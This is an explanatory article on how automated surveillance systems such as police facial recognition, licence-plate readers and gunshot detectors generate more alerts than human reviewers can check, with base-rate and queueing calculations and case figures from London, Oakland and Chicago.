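# When automated surveillance raises more alerts than people can review

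## How automated surveillance works and who is meant to check it

Automated surveillance is the use of software to examine what cameras, payment systems, messaging services and computer networks record, and to notify someone when a person, vehicle, message or transaction may need attention. Banks use it to check customers' transfers, police forces to scan faces in the street, and technology companies to scan messages on their services. The notification is called an *alert*, and in most programmes a person has to review it before anyone makes an arrest, files a report or closes an account. This works as long as there are enough reviewers, but software can raise alerts far faster than organisations can recruit people, which causes much of the trouble with human oversight of these systems.

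### One face, from camera to audit

British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) covers every stage of an automated surveillance system. The force polices Britain's railways, and in February 2026 it began a trial of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with photographs of people the police want to find. The policy gives the example of an offender whom a football banning order forbids to travel to matches abroad, and who may turn up at St Pancras International station before kick-off.

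Before police use facial recognition at a station, a superintendent authorises the deployment and staff draw up a *watchlist*, a list of faces, plates, names or accounts that trigger an alert when the software finds a match. A watchlist is one kind of *reference data*, the stored information against which a system compares new observations. At the station, a camera films everyone who crosses the zone in front of it. The software turns each usable face into a mathematical representation and compares it with the faces on the list. If the similarity score exceeds a *threshold* chosen by the police, the system raises an alert and shows an officer both the camera image and the stored photograph.

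The next step is *case review*, in which a person checks the alert before anybody acts on it. The British Immigration Enforcement's *IE Facial Recognition Policy* calls this "adjudication". The railway officer considers whether the light, the crowd or the man's appearance may have caused a false match, then decides whether to approach him. The force forbids action on an alert alone, so even after a convincing match the officer normally has to make further checks before an arrest.

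The operator logs each alert and its outcome. A central register counts correct alerts and *false alarms*, which are alerts on something other than what the operator wanted to find, and records the perceived age, sex and race of the people concerned. The force reviews each deployment within 31 days, publishes the results and keeps the log for audit. If a face matches nothing, the software deletes the biometric data immediately, and the ordinary video is deleted within 31 days unless the force needs it for an investigation or an approved test. This protects travellers' privacy, but it leaves auditors with almost no evidence of wanted people whom the software failed to recognise.

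Banks monitor payments in much the same way. The system reads a transfer, compares it with stored data and raises an alert. An analyst then either reports the customer or closes the case and leaves a file for later inspection.

### Three ways to raise an alert

Facial recognition flags people by matching their faces to a watchlist. Roadside cameras that read number plates flag stolen cars in the same way, using a list of plates that police call a hot list. If the software misreads a plate, a reviewer can catch the mistake by comparing the camera image with the list entry. But this comparison won't show that the list is out of date, for example because the owner has recovered the car and nobody has removed its plate.

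Other systems apply fixed rules, raising an alert whenever a condition that someone wrote in advance is met. In *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2025) gives the example of a camera owner who asks for a text message if the dog jumps on the couch. A person reviewing such an alert can usually assume that the dog did jump on the couch, and has to decide whether it matters. Newer AI models accept conditions in everyday language, which makes rules easy to write. Users can also tell the software to report anyone who is "behaving suspiciously", and the software then determines what counts as suspicious.

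The remaining method relies on a *baseline*, a stored record of past behaviour from which software decides what counts as unusual. For example, a bank may text a customer when a card she has used for years in one town pays for a hotel abroad. *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* (Woods, Patterson and Roth, 1998) describes a purer case, from a radio observatory in Ohio in 1977. Every 12 seconds the astronomers' computer printed, for each of 50 channels, how many standard deviations the signal stood above the background (a standard deviation measures how much a quantity ordinarily varies). It printed values up to 9 as digits and values from 10 to 35 as the letters A to Z. Anything above 4 or 5 deserved a look. One channel ran 6, E, Q, U, J, 5, with a peak of 30, and the astronomer Jerry Ehman wrote "Wow!" in the margin. The signal never came back. A departure from a baseline shows that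 something is unusual, but the reviewer still has to work out what it is, often with much less information than two photographs provide.

### Checking an alert and checking the programme

People who promise "human oversight" may mean case review, or they may mean *programme oversight*, in which auditors, inspectors, commissions or regulators check the whole system. An organisation can have plenty of one and hardly any of the other.

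London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 and recorded ten false alarms, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). Officers judged all ten matches incorrect and arrested nobody because of them. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that four of the ten people were not stopped. These are the force's own figures, but they illustrate how an officer who can compare two pictures with the person in front of him can catch a mistaken match before it does much harm.

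The BBC report also noted that eight of the ten people were black. An officer handling a single alert could not have seen that, because it shows only in the whole record. Ten cases are too few to establish whether the software treats black people worse, and the answer also depends on who walked past the cameras and who was on the watchlist.

Reviewers also cannot catch the matches that the system misses, because these raise no alert. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a British government guide, cites a 2023 test by the National Physical Laboratory in which the software had an 89% chance of recognising a person on the watchlist. At those settings, about one in ten people on the watchlist would go unrecognised. Reviewing alerts does not establish whether a photograph belongs in the reference data either. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, found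 that police forces need to do more to check that they are entitled to use the images they hold, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

Programme oversight happens after the event, so it cannot help someone an officer is about to stop. It also relies on records, and a log entry of "reviewed, no match" looks the same whether the officer studied both faces or only glanced at them.

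Programme oversight may also lack enforcement power. The government's guide lists two regulators and three further public bodies that inspect, investigate or monitor compliance. One of the three, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, has no power to inspect surveillance cameras or enforce anything about them, as British Transport Police acknowledge. The government now plans a law and an independent body that could pause deployments, which would make programme oversight much more than advisory.

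### The claim under examination

*Review capacity* is the number of alerts the available people can review, or the hours of attention they can give, in a period. The claim is that adding observations and reference data costs little, while review capacity grows only by hiring, and that operators respond to the gap by automating more. If so, a growing share of alerts gets little or no human attention.

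Automated observation is cheap. Stanley cites a calculation that Google's Gemini model could analyse 68,000 photographs for $1.68, and puts the cost of analysing streamed video at roughly 10 cents an hour. At that price, analysing the footage from a camera that runs day and night would cost about $876 a year. He remarks that nobody wants to pay human officers to stand watch where almost nothing ever happens. He also warns that the models remain unreliable, so having people check the alerts may use up part of the saving.

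Reference data can grow almost as easily. British police forces have so far compiled their own watchlists for each deployment and then discarded them. LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital* reports that Ben Russell, the national policing lead for facial recognition, wants a shared national list of serious offenders but would still have forces leave out people unlikely to pass a given camera.

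The Metropolitan Police are moving cameras from vans to lampposts, where officers can monitor them remotely, Computer Weekly reported. The force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, plans more facial recognition and AI analysis of camera footage despite tight budgets, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). This evidence supports the claim only loosely, because it shows a force buying automation when money is short but does not show that the force had run out of reviewers.

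### Bainbridge and data overload

Concern about relying on people to check automated systems is older than this technology. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, published *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on chemical plants, power stations and aircraft cockpits. She described how designers regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but leave them every task the designers cannot work out how to automate. One of those tasks is monitoring the automation.

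Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to monitoring automated plants. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Plants therefore fit an automatic alarm, and she asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also called it "an impossible task" for operators to judge the decisions of a computer that was installed because it made better decisions than they did.

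How far does this carry over to alerts? Only partly, I would expect, in the case of a face match.

The alert prompts the officer to look, and he can compare the pictures himself and ask the man his name. Bainbridge's argument applies more strongly where the reviewer cannot independently check the machine, or where almost nothing turns up. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most training because their operators get so little practice. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes the habit of treating human variability as a liability, and argues that few of the usual engineering remedies would work without people who adapt.

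Woods and colleagues wrote a report on data overload fifteen years after Bainbridge, for the US Air Force and with intelligence analysts in mind. They described a "data availability paradox", in which people could get more and more data but had hardly become better at interpreting it. One common diagnosis was a workload bottleneck, where people had too many items to examine in the time available. The usual remedy for this was software that picks out the relevant items.

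They objected that relevance depends on context. During the 1997 war in Zaire, many reports contained the same basic fact, that a town had fallen to the rebels. The fall of Lubumbashi mattered because of the mineral resources there, and the fall of Kasindi because Ugandan allies had crossed the border. Reports about Laurent Kabila would have looked minor before he emerged as the rebels' leader, so a filter might have discarded them. The three researchers concluded that automation was necessary to ease the bottleneck but would not be enough, because it also gave people new things to learn, monitor and coordinate. Software now handles context much better than it did in 1998, which weakens the case against crude filters, but automation still creates new work for people.

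### The law of stretched systems

Suppose a team can review 100 alerts a day and receives 100. Its employer buys software that halves the time each alert takes, so the team could now handle 200. The employer might keep the volume at 100 and let reviewers spend twice as long on each decision as they now need. Or it might add cameras, lengthen the watchlist or lower the threshold until 200 alerts arrive. According to the "law of stretched systems", organisations tend to increase the volume.

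*Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (Woods, 2002) states that every system runs stretched to its capacity, and that people will exploit any improvement "to achieve a new intensity and tempo of activity". Woods drew on earlier work by Jens Rasmussen and Larry Hirschhorn. *Going Solid* (2005), a paper on hospitals that routinely run at the limit of their capacity, quotes Hirschhorn's blunter version: "As soon as there is some improvement, some new technology, we stretch it". Hollnagel (2018) also credits Hirschhorn.

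Woods's main example comes from a review of the 1991 Gulf War. Designers had built much of the equipment to reduce fatigue and simplify operators' tasks, but commanders exploited every advance to the limit, using it to get people to do more, faster and in more complex ways. Woods blamed pressure for performance and efficiency. That pressure takes effect because someone who wants more output has the authority to raise the pace.

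The new technology can succeed even when the law holds. The team in the example reviews twice as many alerts and may catch twice as many offenders, but it never gets the extra minutes per alert that the purchase seemed to offer. The law predicts that reviewers will stay fully loaded after each improvement, but it does not by itself predict a backlog. A backlog requires something more, such as a number of alerts that keeps growing after the spare capacity has gone.

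It is also a law only in a loose sense. Woods generalised from observations of people at work and did not measure how quickly organisations use up their gains, and "every system" is surely too strong. Anyone can test the law in a particular programme by comparing the number of alerts and the minutes spent on each one before and after the programme adopts a new tool. If the number of alerts stays flat and the minutes rise, the law does not hold in that programme.

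### What would count against the claim

The number of faces scanned is a poor guide to how much work reviewers will get. Between February and July 2026, a police facial recognition trial on the railway scanned more than 500,000 faces in 18 deployments and produced one alert, a false match, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The trial took nearly 100 hours of police time, but no queue of alerts formed. In the Metropolitan Police's Croydon pilot, over 470,000 people passed the cameras and 173 arrests followed, SC Media reported. Reviewers' workload depends heavily on the watchlist, the location and the match threshold.

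British Transport Police also tell commanders to keep a watchlist small enough for the available officers to manage its alerts. If operators generally did this, and continued to do so as they added cameras, review capacity would limit how fast surveillance grew and the claim would be wrong. But one alert in six months hardly tests the rule. The claim would also be wrong if organisations hired reviewers as fast as their alerts grew, if they switched off systems they could not staff, or if software let each reviewer handle more alerts without missing more of what matters.

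## Estimating how many alerts a system will raise

British Transport Police scanned half a million faces and got one alert. In Oakland, California, fewer than 300 roadside cameras produced more than a million alerts in 2025. Much of the difference comes from four quantities: the number of observations, the share that are real targets, how often the software recognises a target, and how often it flags something else by mistake.

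### The base-rate formula

A system scans N observations a day, such as faces, number plates, bank transfers or messages. The *base rate*, π, is the share of observations that are what the system is looking for. The detection rate, s, is the share of these targets that the system flags. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of all other observations that it flags.

Of the N observations, πN are targets, and the software flags πsN of them. The remaining (1 − π)N are not targets, and the software flags (1 − π)fN of those. The day's alerts are the sum:

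alerts = N[πs + (1 − π)f]

*Precision*, the share of alerts that are correct, is the number of correct alerts divided by the total. The N cancels out:

precision = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

Targets are rare in most surveillance, so even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. If the software wrongly flags one person in 1,000, and only one person in 100,000 is a target, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every target who walks past.

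### An invented city

In an example with invented figures, a city's cameras scan 1,000,000 faces a day. Ten of those faces belong to people on the police watchlist, which has 10,000 names. The software recognises a person on the list 90% of the time, so s is 0.9. When it compares two photographs of different people, it wrongly declares a match once in 10 million comparisons.

That last figure is a rate per comparison, but f in the formula is a rate per passer-by. The software compares each face with all 10,000 on the watchlist, and each comparison has a one in 10 million chance of a false match, so the false-alarm rate for innocent passers-by is about one in 1,000. In general, f is roughly the watchlist size multiplied by the false-match rate per comparison.

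Multiplying the watchlist size W by the false-match rate m closely approximates the share of passers-by falsely flagged only while the result is small. The exact expression is 1 − (1 − m)^W. With 10 million names and a false-match rate of 1 in 10 million, multiplying gives 100%, while the exact expression gives about 63%. Both calculations assume that comparisons are independent. In practice, a blurred watchlist photograph may resemble many people, and a few such entries can then cause most of the false alarms.

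The invented city gets 9 correct alerts a day and about 1,000 false ones. That makes about 1,009 alerts a day, of which about 0.9% are correct. The table shows what happens when the city expands the system.

| | Faces a day | Watchlist | Wanted people passing | Correct alerts | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| Twice the faces | 2,000,000 | 10,000 | 20 | 18 | 2,000 | 2,018 |
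| Twice the watchlist | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 20 | 18 | 2,000 | 2,018 |
| Twice both | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 40 | 36 | 4,000 | 4,036 |

The number of alerts is proportional to the number of faces scanned multiplied by the number of people on the watchlist, so doubling both quadruples the number of alerts to review. Precision stays at 0.9% in every row of the table only because the people added to the watchlist are assumed to pass the cameras as often as those already on it. If the people added never visited the city, the last row would have 18 correct alerts among 4,018, and precision would halve.

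The base rate is the hardest quantity to estimate, because nobody knows how many wanted people will walk past. This uncertainty hardly affects the planned workload here. The city would get about 1,005 alerts with 5 wanted people instead of 10, and 1,018 with 20. Precision, however, would be about half as high with 5 and twice as high with 20.

A supplier could truthfully advertise this system as having a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, even though 99% of its alerts are wrong. Published rates divide the number of false alarms by either the number of faces scanned or the number of alerts. The BBC reported a false alert rate of 0.0003% for London's Metropolitan Police, which is a share of faces scanned. The local news site SE Londoner gave the force's rate for 2025 as 0.56%, which makes sense only as a share of alerts. Anyone comparing two systems needs to know what each supplier divided by.

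### How London keeps its count low

The Metropolitan Police's results are very different from those of the invented city. In the year to September 2025, the force made 962 arrests with live facial recognition and recorded only ten false alarms, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The rows of its table *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), which covers the year up to 16 October, add up to 295 deployments, about 4.65 million faces and 2,878 alerts. Most watchlists had between 17,000 and 19,000 names. Officers confirmed 17 of the alerts (0.6%) as false.

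Multiplying the number of faces by the watchlist size gives about 83 billion comparisons, so the software made one confirmed false match per roughly 5 billion comparisons. The force also recorded about 50 alerts as true without confirming them. Even if all of those were false, the rate would be about one in 1.2 billion, far lower than the one in 10 million in the example.

The number of false alerts depends heavily on the threshold, the minimum similarity score that raises an alert. In 2026 the force set it at 0.64 for every deployment. Pairs of photographs that show different people mostly score low, and very few score near the top of the scale, so raising the threshold slightly can remove most false matches. Pairs that show the same person tend to score much higher, so the operator loses fewer of those, though it still loses some, especially when a face is turned away or badly lit.

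At London's false-match rate, the invented city would get about 2 false alarms a day. If the software still recognised nine out of ten wanted people, the city would have 11 alerts instead of 1,009, and 82% of them would be correct.

London's cameras also find people on the list far more often, with about one correct match for every 1,600 faces, compared with about one for every 110,000 in the invented city. The force sends its vans mainly to what it calls crime hotspots, which probably helps. British Transport Police had less success on the railway. When hardly anyone on the list walks past, even a very strict threshold cannot make precision high. A trial in Western Australia fell in between, with 209 alerts from more than 900,000 faces, as Biometric Update reported.

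Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) illustrates how much the number of alerts depends on the site and the watchlist. On 12 December 2025, officers in Manchester city centre used a watchlist of 9,233 people, scanned 40,766 faces and got 15 alerts. The next day, at a shopping precinct in Pendleton, they used a watchlist of 2,734, scanned 1,824 faces and got none. The software made about 75 times as many comparisons between faces and watchlist entries in the city centre as in Pendleton.

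With so few false matches, a longer watchlist adds few false alarms. The Metropolitan Police's list grew by about a tenth between January and October 2026. Had it been ten times as long, the force could have expected about 170 false alarms over those nine months, still less than one a day. But correct matches would also have increased, and each one needs an officer, even if no action follows. At Tooting Broadway on 26 March, officers confirmed all 15 alerts as true and took no action on 12.

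London's count is low because of choices that the force can reverse. SE Londoner reported that 87.5% of the force's alerts in 2020 were false, which is much closer to the figure for the invented city.

### Oakland's million alerts

Oakland's police use cameras from Flock Safety to check number plates against hot lists. The Oakland Police Department's *Transparency Portal* (2025) listed 293 cameras in November 2025. The department's annual report, in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for June, gives 290. According to that report, the cameras read plates 638,747,333 times in 2025 and raised 1,099,837 alerts, about 3,000 a day. The alerts included 620,331 for stolen plates and 33,235 for stolen vehicles.

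The police have turned off alerts for both stolen plates and stolen vehicles. According to their report, these alerts "remain deactivated" because there are too many for the available staff, and the department cannot respond to them given the number of emergency and other calls it receives. Flock was working on a way to turn them on only in quieter hours, but had not finished it. The system still counts the matches but notifies nobody.

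Officers do respond to alerts on vehicles linked to felonies. There appear to have been 3,779 such alerts in 2025, about ten a day. The department's text gives that number for 2024 and a much larger one for 2025, but only 3,779 fits the department's total for 2025.

The cameras came into use in July 2024, so 2025 can be compared with the second half of 2024. Plate reads per day were 70% higher in 2025, while alerts per day more than doubled, from about 1,340 to 3,010. Daily alerts from official lists, such as California's list of stolen vehicles, rose 56%, which the extra reads could easily explain. Daily alerts from custom lists, which Oakland's officers and other police departments compile themselves, rose more than sixfold. Custom lists accounted for 40% of all alerts in 2025, up from 14%, and three-quarters of the custom-list alerts that year came from other departments' lists.

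This seems to have happened because the number of alerts depends on the number of observations multiplied by the size of the watchlist, and both were growing at once. The police did not publish the number of plates on each list, so this explanation is unproven. The newly listed cars may also have passed more cameras than the old ones.

The department also logged 425 "success stories" for 2025, including 162 arrests. Dividing these by the number of alerts would give a very low and meaningless success rate, because the log also includes results from searching stored plate records after a crime, and most of the alerts were of types that nobody was supposed to act on. Officers ran 1,672 of those searches in one 30-day period.

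### One car, many alerts

N is the number of observations, so a stolen car that passes ten cameras can raise ten alerts. If everyone in the invented city walked past three cameras instead of one, the system would raise 3,027 alerts a day. An innocent man who resembles someone on the watchlist may trigger an alert at all three cameras.

Oakland's figures suggest a lot of repetition. The portal recorded 1,450,058 vehicles over 30 days, while the annual total implies more than 52 million plate reads in an average month. If the portal counts each vehicle once, the cameras read each plate about 36 times on average. The same 30 days produced 92,964 alerts, or one for every 16 vehicles, but it is unlikely that one vehicle in 16 was on a hot list.

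Flock and a critic of its system disputed how repetitive the alerts were. Rahul Sidhu, Flock's chief strategy officer, said that any department with limited resources would struggle with so many alerts, according to Carscoops' *Oakland Police Got So Many Stolen Car Flock Alerts They Turned Them* (2026). The critic, Bryan Culbertson, called the alerts useless noise, replying that thieves had taken only 3,000 cars "during this period of time" and that Flock had sent "70x the alerts".

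Culbertson's multiple of 70 implies 210,000 alerts for 3,000 thefts. That matches July to December 2024, when stolen plates and vehicles together produced 210,308 alerts, but not 2025, when they produced 653,566, or 218 for each of 3,000 thefts. He seems to have used the 2024 alerts, so his multiple cannot describe the million alerts under discussion. If there were 3,000 thefts every half-year, the ratio for 2025 would be about 109 alerts per theft.

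His broader point about repeats still holds after the correction, but neither ratio measures repeats. Oakland's cameras check plates against a list for the whole of California, so they also flag cars stolen in other cities or in earlier years. Most of the alerts are for stolen plates rather than stolen cars. To settle the argument, the police would have to publish the number of different plates that raised an alert.

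Repeat alerts can be useful, as when an officer chasing a car wants to know each new place where a camera detects it. Someone estimating the work should still count alerts and distinct targets separately, because software can group ten sightings of one car into a single case, but not sightings of ten different cars.

### Stale records

Alerts on out-of-date entries, such as the plate of a recovered car, also count towards the false-alarm rate, and a stricter threshold does not prevent them.

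Under Oakland's rules, the police department downloads its general hot lists at least once a day. The agencies that maintain the lists may change them more often, so an officer can receive an alert based on a record that the agency has already corrected. If an alert is their only reason to act, officers must first compare the plate and the car with the record and check the record on the state's police network.

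A single stale record can raise many repeat alerts. Suppose a recovered car stays on the list, and its owner drives past four cameras on the way to work and the same four on the way home. The system will raise eight alerts each working day until someone deletes the entry, while a stolen car hidden in a garage will raise none. A small share of stale entries could therefore cause a large share of the alerts.

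Deleting records also takes staff time. Britain's data protection regulator examined the Metropolitan Police's searches of stored face images, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. The regulator could not establish that investigators were following the rules on how long to keep the images they search with. The force deletes images by hand after a review, so a missed review can leave an image on file too long. The finding concerns searches after the event, not live alerts, but any watchlist that relies on people to remove old entries has the same weakness.

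### Drivers with "suspicious" travel histories

Someone has to add each name or license plate to a watchlist, and can usually say why. Software that compares movements with a baseline doesn't need these entries, so it can check every driver for anything unusual. It can also test for more patterns without more cameras.

In September 2025, Grace Knowles, a young woman from Virginia, was driving from New Orleans towards Florida when an officer pulled her over, supposedly for staying too long in the left lane. He asked her to prove she had been in New Orleans, and she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. He then told her he worked for the FBI and that a scan of her plate had revealed "suspicious travel patterns". Stanley (2026) published her account for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in October, in *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving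 Patterns*.

The officer had doubted her because his system showed no sightings of her car in New Orleans. Tom's Guide's *Police are using AI to track where you drive* points out that plate readers record only where a camera has seen a car, so a gap in camera coverage can make a truthful driver seem to be lying. A baseline always has such gaps, and each one can cause a false alarm.

Flock's newer software can find recurring journeys and cars that often appear together, according to a WIRED investigation described by Tom's Guide. Greenwood (2026), in *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*, summarises the ACLU's concern as a shift from investigating known suspects to using people's movements to create suspicion. The Associated Press also uncovered a United States Border Patrol programme in which an algorithm flags vehicles by their origin, destination and route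 (PBS, *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, 2025).

Alerts from pattern searches can be estimated much like those from a watchlist, with patterns in place of names. Suppose that police test 1,000,000 innocent drivers for one suspicious pattern, and that one driver in 10,000 shows it by chance. The software flags 100 people. If police test for 50 such patterns, and the patterns are independent, it flags nearly 5,000. Real patterns overlap, so the number would be lower, but adding a pattern can never reduce the number of people flagged.

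Searching for cars that travel together raises even more false alerts, because the software compares pairs of cars. A million cars make up about 500 billion pairs. Even if only one pair in a billion looked suspicious by chance, the software would flag 500 pairs, and doubling the number of cars would roughly quadruple that.

Stanley predicts that these algorithms will "inevitably sweep in far more innocent people than actual wrongdoers" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Police reportedly pulling motorists over because AI algorithms deem their driving patterns*). Given the formula, he is probably right wherever the offence is rare and the patterns are common among ordinary drivers. But "inevitably" is too strong, because police could require a pattern so unusual that hardly any innocent drivers fit it, much as face recognition can use a strict match threshold.

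His evidence does not show how often such stops happen. The ACLU campaigns against this kind of surveillance, and its report relies on individual accounts. The ACLU has not identified the software behind Knowles's stop, so nobody outside the agency can say which pattern she matched or how many other drivers matched it that day.

The values of s and f are also hard to determine here. An officer who stops a car on a stolen-vehicle alert can find out whether it was stolen, but one who stops a driver over an odd route and finds nothing can't tell whether the alert was false or the driver hid something well. Police could still estimate the workload before using such a tool by running it on a month of stored plate records with notifications switched off and counting the drivers it flags. Learning the precision would take much longer, since they would have to decide what counts as a correct alert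 and then investigate a sample of those drivers.

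## Working out how many reviewers are needed

Once a city knows roughly how many alerts to expect, it can work out how many people it needs by timing the reviews. *Utilisation* is the incoming review work divided by review capacity:

utilisation = (alerts a day × minutes per alert) / reviewer minutes available a day

In the invented city, 1,009 alerts a day at 3 minutes each take 3,027 minutes, or about 50 hours, to review. Breaks, handovers and training take up part of every shift. If each reviewer spends six hours a day on alerts, nine reviewers supply 54 hours, and utilisation is 93%. The city would have to employ at least 13 people to have nine at work every day of the week, and more to cover holidays and sickness.

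This calculation's weak point is its assumption that each alert takes 3 minutes to review. A reviewer can dismiss most false alarms quickly, but a correct alert may lead to phone calls, a stop and a written report. The city's nine correct alerts were fewer than 1% of the total, but if each took an hour and the false ones still took 3 minutes, utilisation would rise to 109%, beyond the team's capacity.

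### Why alerts wait even when the team has time

At 93% the reviewers have enough time on average, but alerts still queue because they arrive irregularly. For a single reviewer, the simplest model of a queue gives:

mean time in the system = service time / (1 − utilisation)

The service time is how long the review takes, and the time in the system runs from the alert's arrival to the end of its review.

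To derive the formula, let W be the mean time in the system, S the service time and ρ the utilisation. When a new alert arrives, an average of L alerts are already with the reviewer. It waits for all of them and then has its own review, so W = LS + S. L also equals the arrival rate multiplied by W. For example, if ten alerts arrive each hour and each stays for half an hour, there are five in the system on average. Since the arrival rate multiplied by S is the utilisation, LS equals ρW. Therefore W = ρW + S, which gives W = S / (1 − ρ).

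The table shows the mean time an alert spends in the system for 3-minute reviews. The last column gives the results when the model is extended to nine people who share one queue, where each alert goes to whoever is free first.

| Utilisation | One reviewer | Nine reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 80% | 15 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 90% | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |
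| 95% | 60 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 300 minutes | 35 minutes |

Reviewers finish alerts much sooner when they share a queue. At 93%, the city's nine reviewers would finish an alert, on average, about 7 minutes after it arrived. If the city instead assigned each reviewer a ninth of the cameras, the average would be about 46 minutes, with the same reviewers and alerts.

Both columns climb steeply near the end. Going from 90% to 99% busy means handling only a tenth more alerts, but each alert takes ten times as long to get through a lone reviewer. Leaving reviewers idle for a tenth of the day keeps the queue short, though a manager may think that time is wasted.

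The model assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate, that reviewers take them in order and drop none, and that the queue has had time to settle. It also assumes that review times vary a lot, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly 3 minutes, alerts sent to a single reviewer would wait half as long to be opened. Real alerts tend to come in bunches, which makes waits longer than the model predicts.

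### Bursts and backlogs

A team with enough reviewers on average can still be behind most of the time. The city's team can review 1,080 alerts a day, 71 more than usually arrive. If a football crowd brings 500 extra alerts one Saturday, the team needs about a week to catch up, and another match the next Saturday could put it behind again. Spare capacity in the quiet week before a match doesn't help, because the team can't review alerts before they arrive.

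When utilisation passes 1, the queue never settles and the formula no longer applies. The backlog grows each day by the number of alerts that arrive beyond what the team can review. With 1,100 alerts a day, the city would fall behind by only 20 a day, which a manager could mistake for a temporary problem. After a year the backlog would be 7,300 and a new alert would wait nearly seven days. A tenth reviewer would raise capacity to 1,200 and stop the growth, but clearing the backlog would take another 73 days.

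If the city doubles both the faces it scans and its watchlist, it gets 4,036 alerts a day and the backlog grows much faster. The same nine people would leave 2,956 alerts unreviewed every day, or nearly 89,000 in a month. To get back to 93% utilisation, the city would need 36 reviewers.

### What gives way

If a city keeps its nine reviewers, something else has to change to handle the overload. The table shows how each of four quantities would have to change if the other three stayed fixed.

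| What gives way | Result at 4,036 alerts a day |
|---|---|
| Waiting time | The backlog grows by 2,956 alerts a day |
| Time per alert | Reviewers have 48 seconds for each alert instead of 3 minutes |
| Share reviewed | Reviewers see 27% of alerts |
| Other work | The city takes 148 hours a day, or about 25 people, from other duties |

An organisation can mix these, and may not choose the mix deliberately. A growing backlog is easy to count, but shorter reviews are much harder to spot from the log. When Oakland's police switched off alerts for stolen plates, they let the share reviewed fall and published the fact.

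Other work can include oversight of the system itself. Oakland also uses microphones that detect gunfire, and its rules call for an annual report giving the race of each person whom the technology affects. In papers for the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's meeting of February 2026, the police asked to be excused from reporting this. They explained that suspects are often unknown and that linking 6,280 alerts from 2024 to the separate records on victims and witnesses "would overwhelm staff capacity". If each alert took ten minutes, the linking would take about 1,050 hours a year, which is less than one full-time job. The request may therefore reflect a shortage of staff time more than the size of the task.

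### Gunshot alerts and emergency calls in Chicago

The best evidence on displaced work comes from Chicago's use of the same technology. ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking, picks up loud bangs through microphones on buildings and lampposts. SoundThinking says software filters out most other noises "so as not to overwhelm the human reviewers", who listen to the rest and alert the police if they hear a gunshot. Chicago police treated each alert as Priority 1, the class for life-threatening emergencies, so officers could not postpone or skip alerts and had to search the area within 25 metres of the alert's location.

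In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares (2026) measured how ShotSpotter affected responses to 911 emergency calls. After it arrived in a district, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer to calls unrelated to gunfire, officers reached the scene 13% later, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9%.

Twelve of Chicago's 22 police districts received the system, on different dates between January 2017 and May 2018. The two economists used this staggered roll-out to compare the change in response times in districts that had just received the system with the change over the same dates in districts that had not. Anything that slowed police across the whole city would affect both groups and cancel out.

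A fuller draft, Topper and Ferrazares (2024), used about 3.6 million Priority 1 calls from 2016 to 2022 and reached similar estimates. Dispatch took about 64 seconds longer, compared with an average of 4.7 minutes, and arrival took about 104 seconds longer, compared with an average of 12.9 minutes. Only about 3% of these calls ended in an arrest to begin with, so the 9% fall means two or three fewer arrests per 1,000 calls.

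The delays were also larger when officers were scarcer and when there were more alerts. On days when a district had fewer officers than usual, dispatch slowed by 27%, compared with 14% on better-staffed days. Officers arrived nearly 3 minutes later during the evening watch, when there were many gunshot alerts, but the delay was close to zero during the day watch, when there were few. This pattern is hard to explain unless the alerts were taking up officers' time.

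Chicago had about 70 alerts a day. On average, more than three officers went to each one and spent about 20 minutes at the scene, for a total of about 75 officer-hours a day, according to the draft. Based on the draft's averages, this is only about half a percent of the hours that police worked in the 12 districts. *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* (VerBruggen, 2025), a review for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, also found that alerts take a small share of officers' total time, though the burden is greatest for short-staffed departments.

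A little extra work can cause a long delay if the people doing it are already busy. In the single-reviewer formula, adding 1% more work at 95% utilisation increases an alert's time in the system by almost a quarter. Chicago's alerts also clustered in the evening and at night, and went to the officers who answer urgent calls. The extra work would explain the delay only if those officers were already almost fully occupied.

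The alerts may not explain all of the 104-second delay. Topper and Ferrazares estimated that each additional alert in a district delayed the average arrival by 8 seconds that day. A district with the system had about six alerts a day, which would add up to 48 seconds, less than half of the delay. Something else may have slowed police in the same districts, or the daily estimate may miss part of the alerts' effect.

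The study has other limits. The city started with the most violent districts rather than choosing at random, although response times there showed no visible upward trend in the year before. Police support centres opened in many of the same districts, on dates that differed by 73 days on average, but accounting for them changed the results little. About 45% of arrival times are missing, probably because officers failed to log them, but the dispatch times are complete. Without the ten districts that never had the system, the estimates stayed positive but became too imprecise to be conclusive.

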